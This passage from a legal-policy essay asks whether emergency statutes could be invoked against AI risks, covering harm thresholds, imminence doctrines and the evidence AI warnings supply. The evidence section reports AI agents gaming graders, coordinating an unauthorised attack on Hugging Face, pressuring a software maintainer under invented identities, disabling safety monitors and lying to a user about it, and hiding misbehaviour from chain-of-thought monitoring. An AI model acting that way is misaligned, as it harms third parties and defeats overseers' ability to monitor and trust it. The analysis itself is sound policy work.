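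Biden's order is the nearest precedent for using emergency powers because of what a model might be able to do, but it did not declare an AI emergency. The emergency was the hacking, which had been going on for years, and the order treated AI as a new development within it. The rules would have applied to cloud companies and their foreign customers. For reports from American AI developers about their own models, the order relied on a different statute, the Defense Production Act. The administration may have thought that IEEPA did not cover a purely domestic laboratory, or may have seen no need to test the point. *The White House*, a chapter on the president's existing powers from the think tank Center for American Progress, lists IEEPA among the laws that might be useful for AI, but its proposals were meant to start a discussion and needed further vetting.

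President Donald Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished the cloud rules. The cyber emergency remained in effect, and in June 2025 Trump amended the 2015 order so that its sanctions apply only to foreign persons.

The other emergency, which Biden declared in August 2023 over foreign advances in sensitive technologies, also continued under Trump. The Treasury's rules restricting American investment in Chinese technology companies took effect in January 2025, and that December Congress gave such restrictions their own statutory basis. Both emergencies were still in force at the end of 2025, and each lapses unless the president renews it every year. The investment emergency is the more useful precedent for a warning, because it rested on what other countries might do with a technology they were still developing, but it doesn't solve the problem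 of a domestic source.

### Four AI harms and the British list

An attack on the power grid is the easiest of four possible AI catastrophes to match to the harms listed in section 19. The list includes disruption of energy, and a long blackout would soon affect communications, transport and hospitals, which are also listed. Baroness Scotland said in November 2004 that a power cut affecting a few hundred people would not be enough, but that a long loss of electricity across an area housing millions might be.

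An engineered pathogen threatens illness and loss of life, and its release could also count as contamination with biological matter under the separate list of environmental harms. A model that can explain how to make a virus is harder to link to the illness, because somebody still has to make the virus, and a company's lawyer might argue that only that person would cause the deaths. The phrase "may cause" is probably broad enough to include the model. In a 1998 pollution case, the House of Lords held that a company had caused diesel to enter a river even though a stranger may have opened the tap on its tank. Judges have since confined that decision largely to pollution offences, but an emergency statute is also meant to protect the public, so a broad reading would not be surprising.

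Loss of control with no damage yet is a harder case, because the list does not include it. Suppose a model has copied itself to rented servers abroad and done nothing since. Its operators have lost control of it, but nobody is ill and every service is working. Ministers would have to show what the model might do next. Evidence that it had collected passwords for a hospital network would link the escape to a listed harm. If they knew only that the model had escaped, they would be relying on a general belief that uncontrolled AI is dangerous, which may be true but is weak evidence that this situation threatens serious damage.

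Ministers can amend the list by order, with the approval of both Houses, but they can only add the disruption of a "supply, system, facility or service", which is too narrow to solve this problem. Lord Avebury doubted in 2004 that anyone could imagine a future system that would need adding. AI services would now be a plausible entry. Adding them would make it easier to declare an emergency when those services stopped working, but would do little to address harm from a model that nobody could shut down.

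An earlier version of the bill would have been more helpful, because it let ministers specify, with Parliament's approval, that a particular event or class of event counted as an emergency. Peers objected that this would let the government define the word as it liked. Baroness Scotland defended the power with the example of the millennium bug, the computer date fault expected on 1 January 2000, on which Parliament could have given its view in advance. She then agreed to remove the power, on the ground that emergencies tend to arrive with little warning. AI may be an exception, since tests and company letters can provide months of warning. A similar power survives in Part 1 of the Act, but it affects only the planning duties of councils and emergency services.

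Mass unemployment would probably not qualify, because the definition no longer includes economic stability and none of the listed harms naturally covers job losses. A minister might cite "disruption of a supply of money", but the peers who discussed money had in mind banks and benefit offices that could not make payments. Workers who lose their jobs to AI have less money even though payment systems still work. The Cabinet Office notes also say that even disruption of financial institutions does not necessarily constitute an emergency.

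The remaining argument is that unemployment may cause homelessness and illness. But any deep recession may do the same, and Parliament seems to have meant to exclude recessions. A very sudden collapse that left people unable to buy food would be a stronger case, because ministers could then rely on the food shortage.

### How large the harm must be

California's SB 53, an AI safety law in force since 1 January 2026, gives a rough idea of what legislators mean by an AI catastrophe. Its definition of catastrophic risk refers to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Zhang and colleagues use a similar scale, at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars, and note that it fits the most severe tier in China's natural disaster relief plan. These figures are more precise than anything in the British definition,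 but they do not trigger any emergency powers.

The British Act sets no number for "serious" damage. For emergency regulations, the damage must also be to human welfare in the United Kingdom, one of its four parts or an English region, whereas councils must plan for serious damage in any "place". The minister Lord Bassam said on 15 September 2004 that if the planning duties had used the national threshold, they would not have covered the King's Cross fire or the Hillsborough stadium disaster (Hansard 2004). The fire killed 31 people and the stadium disaster killed 97. An AI incident could therefore exceed California's figure for deaths and still be too small or too local for British emergency regulations.

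Mactaggart said a repeat of the 1953 floods, which killed 307 people and made 30,000 homeless, might be an emergency. She added that even then, ministers could not use the powers if existing laws were enough.

Between these examples the threshold is uncertain, and ministers disagreed about a recent case. Mactaggart told the Commons committee in February 2004 that, of all the episodes the government had dealt with, the fuel protests of 2000 were the most likely to have triggered the new powers, because of the danger to health services. That October, Baroness Scotland told the Lords she thought the same protests would not have met the definition. Given this disagreement over a crisis they had lived through, ministers are unlikely to agree easily about the forecast size of an AI disaster.

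Australia's test is "nationally significant harm", which means harm with a significant national impact because of its "scale or consequences". The harm must be of a listed kind, such as harm to health, damage to property or disruption of an essential service. Because its consequences alone can make it nationally significant, the immediate damage can be modest. If a model disabled the country's air traffic control for two days and every aircraft landed safely, the incident would fall well short of California's casualty figure but could easily be nationally significant.

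## How soon the harm must be

Even if ministers can point to a dangerous model and a listed harm, they may still have to show that the harm is imminent. "Imminent" ordinarily means near in time, usually within days or weeks. A stricter reading requires the harm to be nearly certain, whenever it would occur. A third reading allows the harm to be years away if the government is about to lose its last chance to prevent it.

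Of the general emergency statutes in Britain, Canada, India, Australia and New Zealand, only Canada's uses the word "imminent" to define an emergency, and it does so for three of its four types. Canada has declared only one emergency under the statute, in 2022, and it was of the fourth type, a public order emergency, so Canadian courts have not had to interpret the statute's use of "imminent". No reported British case appears to have depended on the meaning of "about to occur", the phrase in the British statute. Most of the authority on how soon the harm must be therefore comes from other areas of law, such as human rights treaties, disputes between states, and American rules on waste and electricity, and a British judge would treat nearly all of it as analogy.

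In the British definition, "about to occur" most naturally means near in time. Astronomers are certain that a total solar eclipse will cross Cornwall in 2090, but nobody would say that it is about to occur. Under the last-chance reading, the phrase would mean that ministers could not safely wait. But the explanatory notes to the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* list an urgent need for new rules as a separate condition, which would then add little. Ready Scotland's *Emergency powers* advises that ministers can use the powers "pre-emptively" against an expected emergency, but that guidance does not bind a court or specify how early is too early.

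### Human rights law

Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights lets a state suspend some rights during a "public emergency threatening the life of the nation". It only excuses what would otherwise be a breach and gives a government no new powers, so it is not an emergency statute. But its condition is similar to those in emergency statutes, and it would apply directly if British ministers wanted emergency regulations that the Convention normally forbids, such as regulations allowing an AI company's engineers to be detained without trial.

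The usual test comes from the *Greek case* of 1969. Army officers had seized power in Athens in April 1967 and claimed to have forestalled a communist takeover. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints before they could reach the Court, said that an emergency must be "actual or imminent". It must also affect the whole nation, threaten the organised life of the community, and be too serious for normal measures. A majority found that no takeover had been imminent, partly on evidence that the Greek police and military had not seriously expected one.

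That last point could matter for AI. If a government told the public in May that a model was safe to use, and the company reported nothing new afterward, a claim in June that the same model was about to cause a catastrophe would look weak.

The Strasbourg court's 2009 decision in *A v United Kingdom* is more helpful to governments. After the September 11 attacks, Britain suspended the right to liberty so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. Al-Qaeda had not yet attacked Britain, but the Court accepted that the authorities could fear an imminent attack, in the sense that "an atrocity might be committed without warning at any time". It added that imminence did not require a state to "wait for disaster to strike". Britain lost the case because it had detained only foreigners, although some British citizens posed the same threat.

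The judgment is still one of the authorities that treat imminence as a question of time. It relaxes the need for a date, but the harm must be possible at any time, not just at some time. An existing model that its engineers doubt they can stop could do damage on any given day, while a model that somebody may build in 2029 could not. The British government also had evidence of people who wanted to attack and of an organisation that had just killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. A laboratory's finding about a model may show that it can do harm without showing that anyone, or anything, is trying to.

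The Court also noted that its case law had never required an emergency to be temporary. On that point, its case law is more favourable to warnings of permanent loss of control than Canada's statute, which covers only temporary situations.

### Distant but certain perils

The *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* judgment of 1997 is the authority for requiring near certainty. Hungary had agreed with Czechoslovakia to build a system of dams on the Danube, then stopped work in 1989, saying the dams would damage the environment and Budapest's drinking water. Hungary relied on necessity, a defence that can excuse a state for breaking an international obligation when it faces a "grave and imminent peril". The International Court of Justice had to decide whether damage that would develop slowly could be imminent.

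In paragraph 54, the Court said that imminence meant "immediacy" or "proximity" and required far more than the fear of a possible peril. A long-term peril might still be imminent once a state had established that it was no less "certain and inevitable" for being far off. Hungary's argument failed because the dangers it described were uncertain as well as distant.

This is only an analogy, and it fits emergency statutes awkwardly. If engineers could prove that the flood wall would fail in twenty years, the paragraph might allow a government to call the failure imminent. The law of necessity limits this by also requiring that the state have no other way to protect itself. If a court borrowed the passage on certainty without that condition, a government might be able to declare an emergency over a distant harm that it could prevent by other means.

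The judgment does not help with most AI warnings, because experts disagree about whether an AI catastrophe will happen at all, and a minister could hardly call one certain and inevitable. The passage would be useful only if the evidence became much stronger while the expected date stayed distant. For example, researchers might show that a widely used model contained a flaw that was bound to disable hospital systems on a known date three years away.

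### A present danger and a later injury

Under American waste law, a danger can be imminent even if the injury would come later. The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act allows lawsuits over waste that "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment" to health or the environment. In *Meghrig v KFC Western* (1996), a restaurant company sued the previous owners of its land for the $211,000 it had spent removing oil-contaminated soil. The Supreme Court ruled against the company because the waste no longer endangered anyone. The Court said the threat had to be "present now", although its impact might not be felt until later.

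*Maine People's Alliance v Mallinckrodt* (2006) applied this to mercury that a chemical plant had released into the Penobscot River. The company argued that the law required the harm to be sooner and better proved. The federal appeals court in Boston disagreed and upheld an order making the company pay for a study of the river. It said the threat had to be "close at hand", but the harm could come later. It gave the example of a carcinogen that escapes today and may cause cancer in twenty years.

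A stolen model looks much like that carcinogen, because the copy is already in the wrong hands, even if nobody uses it for a year. A model still in training is more like a chemical that a factory plans to make. It may be a good reason for regulation, but it is not a present danger. But Congress wrote "may present" into a pollution law whose usual remedies are cleaning up and stopping further pollution, and a court might require a more imminent injury before it allowed a government to confiscate property by decree.

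*Iowa Environmental Council, et al v. EPA, et al* (2026), an Eighth Circuit case, concerned the use of an emergency power. In March 2026, the US Army found that 68 drums of lead azide, an explosive used in detonators, had become unstable at a plant in Iowa. In November, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued an emergency permit to blow up the drums in place. Two environmental groups objected that lead dust could settle on homes as far as 100 miles away. The court refused to suspend the permit because the groups had not shown that they were likely to win.

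The EPA's *Respondents’ Opposition to Petitioners’ Emergency Motion for Stay* (2026) argued that the drums at issue "could explode at any time", that cold weather was increasing the risk, and that this was an imminent and substantial endangerment. The danger had existed for at least eight months without an accident. The case therefore gives some support to the view that a danger can be an emergency even if nobody can predict when the harm will occur, although the ruling was preliminary and concerned a permit.

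An AI company that cannot reliably shut down its own model might be in a similar position. The Army had better evidence, however, because chemists know why degraded lead azide explodes. Nobody can yet use a model's test results to calculate how likely the model is to do harm on a given day.

### Hurricanes before landfall

US presidents regularly declare emergencies based on forecasts. President Joe Biden approved one for Florida on 7 October 2024, two days before Hurricane Milton made landfall. The Stafford Act allows this because its definition of an emergency includes situations where federal help is needed to avert a catastrophe. This practice is evidence of how officials read an emergency statute, but few people have reason to challenge a declaration that mainly brings them help.

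A state's governor must normally ask for the declaration, put the state's own emergency plan into effect, and show that the state cannot cope without federal help. Under Federal Emergency Management Agency guidance, if the governor asks before a storm makes landfall, the impact must also be imminent and one that could cause a major disaster. The governor must identify needs that exist before the storm arrives, such as buses for an evacuation, and the aid is usually limited to meeting those needs.

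In practice, emergency declarations are consistent with requiring the harm to be near in time, but they do not require it to be nearly certain. At the end of August 2019, President Donald Trump approved an emergency declaration for Florida as Hurricane Dorian approached, but the storm turned north and never made landfall in the state. That change of course did not make the declaration unlawful.

It also fits the last-chance reading, since buses are useless once the roads have flooded. With hurricanes, the last chance to act comes only a few days before the harm, so officials seldom have to choose between the two readings. They did have to choose in a dispute over a coal plant.

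### Predicted power shortages

The J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan was due to close at the end of May 2025. On 23 May, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered it to keep running under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which allows temporary orders when the secretary determines that "an emergency exists". Unlike a general emergency statute, the provision covers only electricity, but the dispute over the order is the closest thing to a direct test of the last-chance reading.

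The evidence for the emergency was a forecast. The organisation that assesses the reliability of North America's grid had found an "elevated risk" that reserves in the Midwest would run short in periods of high demand or low output. But the regional grid operator had secured enough capacity in its latest auction, although it expected supply to be tight that summer. No blackout was under way, and nobody had predicted one for a particular day.

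Opponents argued that the shortage was not imminent. The Department of Energy replied in its *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2025) that requiring imminence "makes no sense" for a shortage of power stations. Companies generally cannot bring a retired plant back within days, so a secretary who had to wait until a blackout was imminent could do nothing useful about it. The department repeated in a March 2026 court brief that emergencies need not be imminent, as Utility Dive reported.

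Michigan and several environmental groups took the opposite view, telling the court that an emergency meant "sudden, unexpected, imminent conditions requiring an immediate response", according to Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review—Reviewed*. In a challenge to another of the department's orders, the Public Interest Organizations' *Motion to Intervene and Request for Rehearing and Stay* went further and argued that a shortfall also had to be certain. That requirement is hard to defend, because grid operators never know for sure that a heatwave will cause blackouts, and it would be foolish to make them wait until they did.

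The judges saw the difficulty on both sides. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Debate Energy Emergency Keeping Coal Plants Open* (2026) reported a question at the May hearing about a significant shortage that would not happen "for a little while" but that somebody might have to avert now. Inside Climate News' *What Is an Energy Emergency?* reported that Judge Robert Wilkins asked whether climate change was an emergency, since scientists did not expect devastation tomorrow but many people thought it needed action today. Michigan's lawyer answered that other regulators were responsible for long-term risks.

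In *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy*, decided on 11 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit ruled against the department. It held that section 202(c) applies when the department identifies a risk of substantial harm from inadequate supply that "calls for immediate action by DOE in particular", rather than by the states. Michigan's regulators and the grid operator had already approved a plan in which new sources would more than replace the lost power, so the circumstances the department cited did not justify the order.

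This holding is a compromise between the two sides' positions. It requires only a "risk" of harm, not certainty, and "immediate" describes the action rather than the shortage. A government that has to act today to prevent a shortage next month could meet that part of the test. But the court did not accept that one plant's approaching closure was enough by itself. *Court rejects DOE 'emergency' order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep* (Howland, 2026) quoted the court's concern that the department's reading "invites frequent federal interventions".

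The second half of the holding, about the department "in particular", depends on the states' long-standing control over power stations and may not apply to AI. The first half applies more easily. If a company warned ministers about a model due to finish training next year, a court following this approach would ask what the ministers had to do that week.

A coalition of states led by West Virginia asked the full court to reconsider the September ruling, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*. That ruling struck down only the first order, which had expired in August 2025. On 13 November the department issued its seventh order for the same plant, Walton (2026) reported in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*. Wright had also blocked the closure of several other old plants, and Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability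 of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026) noted in June that challenges to those orders were on hold until the Campbell decision.

The Department of Energy also uses the same power in the traditional way. Its *Energy Secretary Secures Grid Across 17 States Amid Period of Hot Weather* (2026) announced an emergency order in July to reduce the risk of blackouts during hot weather. Such an order is much closer to a hurricane declaration, because the dangerous weather has arrived or is only days away.

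### Three forecasts with numbers

The readings are easier to compare with numbers, which are invented here.

- **The flood.** There is a 60 per cent chance that a river will flood a town within two days.
- **The general forecast.** A panel of experts puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2 per cent over the next five years, spread evenly over the period. The panel cannot say which company's model would cause it.
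- **The break-in.** Thieves are inside an AI company's network. Unless the government cuts the company's connections, there is a 60 per cent chance that they will copy a model's weights within two days. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable computers. Nobody can recall the copies. If the thieves succeed, there is a one in thirty chance of a catastrophe over the following five years, also spread evenly.

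The chance of catastrophe from the break-in is 60 per cent of one in thirty, or 2 per cent. The general forecast and the break-in therefore carry the same overall risk over almost the same period, but they differ in when the government can still act.

If the injury must be near in time, only the flood qualifies. The general forecast covers five years, or 1,826 days, so the chance of an AI catastrophe in any two-day period is about one in 46,000. The flood is about 27,000 times as likely over the next two days. Even over 30 days, the longest a set of British emergency regulations can last, the chance of an AI catastrophe is about one in 3,000. The figures for the break-in are no higher, because the thieves would still have to copy the model and use it.

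If the danger must be near but the injury may come later, as in the mercury case, the break-in does qualify, because there is a 60 per cent chance that criminals will have an irretrievable copy within two days. The general forecast still does not qualify, because it identifies no particular dangerous thing that exists or is about to exist.

A test of near certainty would exclude all three cases, including the flood, which is only 60 per cent likely. A government bound by that test could not evacuate the town, so near certainty cannot be the right test for an emergency power. A weaker test would require only that harm be more likely than not. The flood would meet it, and both AI cases would fall far short. A minister could argue that the break-in still qualifies because the copying, which is 60 per cent likely, is itself the emergency, since a threatening situation counts before any damage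 occurs.

Under the last-chance reading, the flood qualifies because the roads will soon be impassable, and the break-in qualifies because the government can cut the connections today but can't retrieve the weights on Thursday. The general forecast does not qualify yet, because Parliament could still pass a law in time to reduce most of the risk. If that took a year, about 0.4 percentage points of the 2 per cent risk would fall within that year, and the law could still reduce the other 1.6.

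| Reading | Flood | General forecast | Break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury near in time | Yes | No | No |
| Danger near in time, injury may come later | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harm near certain | No | No | No |
| Harm more likely than not | Yes | No | Only if the copying counts as the harm |
| Last chance to prevent the harm | Yes | Not yet | Yes |

None of these readings depends on the size of the harm. When the catastrophe could kill millions, 0.4 percentage points may be a lot of risk to accept, but how courts weigh severity against probability is a separate question.

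### Whether the last-chance reading has a limit

Suppose the chance of catastrophe after the break-in were one in 30,000 instead of one in 30. The overall risk would fall to about one in 50,000, but the two-day deadline would be the same. If a last chance to act were enough, the government could still declare an emergency. For this reason, critics of the last-chance reading say that it has no natural limit. Almost any irreversible step, such as publishing a model's weights, creates a last chance to prevent something, and companies take such steps all the time.

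According to Inside Climate News, Judge Cornelia Pillard raised a similar objection in the Campbell case when she asked the government's lawyer, Robert Stander, "What's the limiting factor in your reading?" He replied that an order needed substantial evidence "commensurate with the scope of the order". That standard would exclude wild guesses, but it doesn't limit how far ahead a government may look, since a well-documented risk can last for decades.

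In the Bloomberg Government opinion piece *Trump's Energy Emergency Enables Urgent Infrastructure Moves* (2025), an energy executive praised Trump's declaration of a national energy emergency for having "no natural time limit" and giving agencies continuing authority. Klass and Owen were more critical in *The President and the Power Grid* (2026), describing the coal orders as using powers designed for war and sudden emergencies to keep utilities from retiring old plants.

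A government can also create a deadline by describing its options narrowly. It may have had to act by May 2025 to keep the Campbell plant open, but it could still have prevented blackouts after that. Benjamin Chagnon, a lawyer for the environmental groups, told the court that the region could import electricity or reduce demand on hot days. Ministers could make the same mistake with AI. If equally capable weights were already free to download, the break-in would be a last chance to stop one theft, but stopping it would do almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

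The best reply is to add conditions to the last-chance reading. The government should have to identify a specific event after which it could no longer effectively prevent the harm, and have good evidence that the event is close and that serious harm could well follow. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, describes a similar condition on self-defence. Most of its experts thought that a state could strike first in its last window of opportunity, but only if the attacker was clearly committed to an armed attack.

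The original break-in would probably meet these conditions. The version with a one in 30,000 chance probably would not, because serious harm would be too unlikely. The conditions set no exact figure for how likely the harm must be, but judges apply words such as "serious" and "substantial" without figures in many areas of law, so this is not a strong reason to reject the reading.

Expiry dates are a weaker safeguard when emergency measures can be renewed. Each Campbell order could last only 90 days, yet a series of them kept the plant open for well over a year after it was due to close. To cover the five years of the general forecast, British ministers would have to make about 60 sets of regulations in a row. Parliament would probably stop approving them long before then, but the Act's wording does not limit the number.

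A test of how soon the harm must be is even harder to apply to a gradual loss of control, because people might realise only years afterwards that they had passed the point of no return. If a government had to identify that point in advance, it could never use its emergency powers, but if it did not have to, it could claim every week that this was the last chance to act.

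## What evidence AI warnings supply

However a court interpreted imminence, a minister would need evidence that the danger was real and could cause serious harm. Findings about AI capabilities, worrying AI behaviour and developers' warnings each provide only part of that evidence.

### Capability findings

Testers often measure a model's hacking ability with "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model must break into a computer system and find a hidden string of characters. A harder test is a cyber range, a simulated network on which an attack takes many steps. In both tests, the testers give the model a target, software for running commands, and a limit on how much text it may process, then count its successes over repeated attempts.

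In April 2026, Anthropic announced an AI model called Claude Mythos Preview, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on both individual hacking tasks and a simulated attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16.

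These results are good evidence that the model can attack a weakly defended network if somebody tells it to and gives it a way in. AISI claimed little more than that. The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. The tests also did not show whether a real attack was likely.

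Ten attempts is a small sample, so 3 successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The uncertainty may not matter much to a minister, since an attacker who can try again needs only one success.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of whether the model could turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. It did so 181 times, whereas Anthropic's previous model had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. The flaws were in an old version of Firefox and the next version had fixed them, so the figure measures the model's skill rather than new dangers to Firefox users. Anthropic also reported that engineers with no formal security training had asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had woken to a complete, working attack, which is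 relevant to how many people could misuse such a model.

Outsiders could not check most of the flaws Anthropic had found, because more than 99 per cent were still unpatched and publishing them would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify. As a partial remedy, they published digital fingerprints of some of the withheld documents, which will let others confirm later that the company had them at the time. Contractors also reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 per cent of cases.

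Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher and frequent sceptic about AI risk, dismissed the reaction to Mythos as "drama", according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. LeCun argued that smaller or cheaper models could achieve similar results. AISI's figures are partial evidence against this, because no other model it had tested could finish the simulated attack. If LeCun was right, however, the danger would be more widespread, since more people can get cheap models.

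Tests can understate danger. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, which the earlier version had failed, in 3 of 10. A finding can therefore go out of date without the company announcing a new model. Scores also depend on how much text the testers let the model process. To compare models over time, the institute caps this at 2.5 million tokens, or fragments of text. In its simulated attacks, the models were still improving at 100 million tokens, so a low score may only mean that the testers stopped early.

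Tests can also overstate what a model can do, because a model that cheats may appear to have a skill it lacks. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model examined for cheating sometimes attempted it, for example by looking for solutions online or attacking the testing software. The institute's staff read transcripts to catch cheating, and to their knowledge no successful cheating affected their published results. Asking the models about their behaviour was much less reliable. They did not consistently admit what they had done, and described it as wrong less than half the time.

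Cheating is a reason to doubt a capability finding, but it is also concerning in itself. In one of the institute's tests, which a mistake had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service in a failed attempt to get into the institute's systems. A few weeks after the institute published this, its staff and OpenAI's had both dealt with much more serious cases.

### The Hugging Face incident

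In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an unreleased research model and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. It ran tens of thousands of agents, AI systems that use software tools to work through tasks on their own, and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. By one estimate, 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks could not be solved in the permitted way.

Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research investigated the behaviour of a group of AI agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. These agents were mostly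 trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group.

According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of the server workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and took full control of at least one machine. They also obtained login credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI said its own customers' data was unaffected. It called this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation.

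This is much stronger evidence of danger than a score on a simulated network. The agents attacked a real company without being told to, and they got past safeguards that OpenAI had believed were adequate. The incident also showed that a company can miss warning signs. A monitoring tool flagged the agents' activity on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal server, and it shut the server down. It resumed its hacking tests two days later, and the agents were communicating again by 8 July. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

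OpenAI made its role public on 21 July, about a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. By 23 July, it reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family. A minister who wanted emergency powers that week would have had to argue that the danger was continuing, perhaps because other companies' agents could carry out similar attacks.

The incident is also limited as evidence because OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. When it repeated the tests with the instructions and software that its public products use, the models' tendency to break into systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. This drop is more reassuring about a single agent than about a service that runs millions of them.

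Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which is what a minister would most need to know. OpenAI set the investigation's scope and could remove confidential material from the report, although the investigators described the important removals when they could not print the details. They spent six days at OpenAI and could not question the research model directly. Because there was too much material to read, they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse much of it, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained records that the agents had faked, mostly as small experiments.

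### Two later disclosures

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge that AISI gave seven models in July 2026, in 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. One agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

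The institute found no resulting harm, and it stopped the tests within about an hour of the first alert, although the behaviour had begun three days earlier. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off their developers' filters. It did not know how likely the behaviour was elsewhere, or when the agent understood that its targets were real. But a different organisation ran these tests, and a different company's model took most of the actions, so it is hard to attribute the Hugging Face attack to one badly designed experiment. Both cases involved a difficult hacking task with some safeguards switched off, and neither provides much evidence about how agents behave in ordinary use.

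In October, OpenAI disclosed two cases from ordinary programming work inside the company. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that on 3 October an agent had switched off automatic alerts to the security team. It had taken an earlier instruction not to send messages during another part of the job as a reason to stop the alerts. In a case discovered on 6 October, an agent moving a program to a new system removed a safety monitor to make the program match an example, then told the user it had not. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) added that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring turned off.

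OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents were too eager to finish the job, but that it had no "satisfying explanation". Alternatively, the models may tend to avoid being watched. Researchers could test this by giving agents the same task with a safety monitor in some runs and an unimportant component in others. If the agents removed both equally often, over-persistence would be the better explanation. OpenAI is developing tests for a tendency to evade monitoring, but good ones are hard to design. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* described an AISI report that criticised many tests of hidden misbehaviour for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses and control conditions.

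Neither October case is known to have caused damage. They matter mainly because a government would rely on monitoring, among other safeguards, when deciding that a situation was not yet an emergency.

### Warnings from developers

Days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, 1,293 employees of leading AI companies signed a public statement. It called for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and senior scientists at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that AI companies host outside evaluators and coordinate checkpoints on their models' capabilities. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it the same day.

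The agreement among competitors is some evidence that the proposals are more than marketing, since a firm only advertising its own product would have little reason to want its rivals' signatures. But like most of the industry's warnings, the proposals concern the whole field and name no particular model or date, so they support a new law better than they support emergency regulations.

Developers may have commercial reasons for issuing a warning, but some disclosures are plainly bad for business. OpenAI gained no obvious commercial advantage from revealing that one of its agents had lied to a user about removing a safety monitor. English and American courts have long treated some statements against the speaker's interest as more reliable than others, and a minister could sensibly treat such disclosures the same way.

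A warning is also more useful when it comes with a measurement. Developers often monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. The Stack reported OpenAI's finding that its Astra model wrote less "incriminating information about the model's misbehavior", and that its reasoning was more often short or empty. This prompted the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to publish an essay warning of "unchecked alien intelligence". OpenAI summarised the essay as a call for stronger safeguards and international coordination. The finding about Astra is much better evidence than the phrase about alien intelligence, because other testers could repeat the measurement and it shows that a safeguard has weakened.

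Staff may also describe their fears to journalists anonymously. Ministers should be more cautious with such accounts, since they may not know whether the speaker has worked on the model or is repeating office gossip. But they should not ignore these accounts, because an employee who might be sacked for speaking may have no other way to raise the alarm. They should ask the company for the tests that worried its staff.

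Experts disagree widely about the long-term risk, and that is unlikely to change soon. At one end, LeCun is sceptical about Mythos. At the other, Stix and colleagues argue that society is highly unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat forever, because ordinary malfunctions would still occur even if researchers learned to give AI systems the right goals. They give no date, and no probability for any particular scenario. Both views are compatible with there being no emergency this month. A minister deciding whether a particular model is dangerous would learn more from the details of that model than from experts' general outlook.

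### From a finding to a catastrophe

Suppose a laboratory finds that a new model can shut down the software that controls a simulated power grid. Several further steps would have to occur before a catastrophe happened. The table lists them with invented probabilities for the coming year. Each is the chance that a step happens if all the earlier ones have, so multiplying them gives the chance of the whole chain.

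| Step | What has to happen | Chance of this step | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model can also shut down the real grid's software | 90% | 90% |
| Access | A criminal obtains the model, or somebody connects it to systems from which it can reach the grid | 50% | 45% |
| Intent or misaligned action | The criminal decides to attack, or the model does so against its operators' wishes | 20% | 9% |
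| Failed safeguards | Filters, monitoring and the grid's own defences do not stop the attack | 20% | 1.8% |
| Failed response | Engineers cannot restore power before many people die | 10% | 0.18% |

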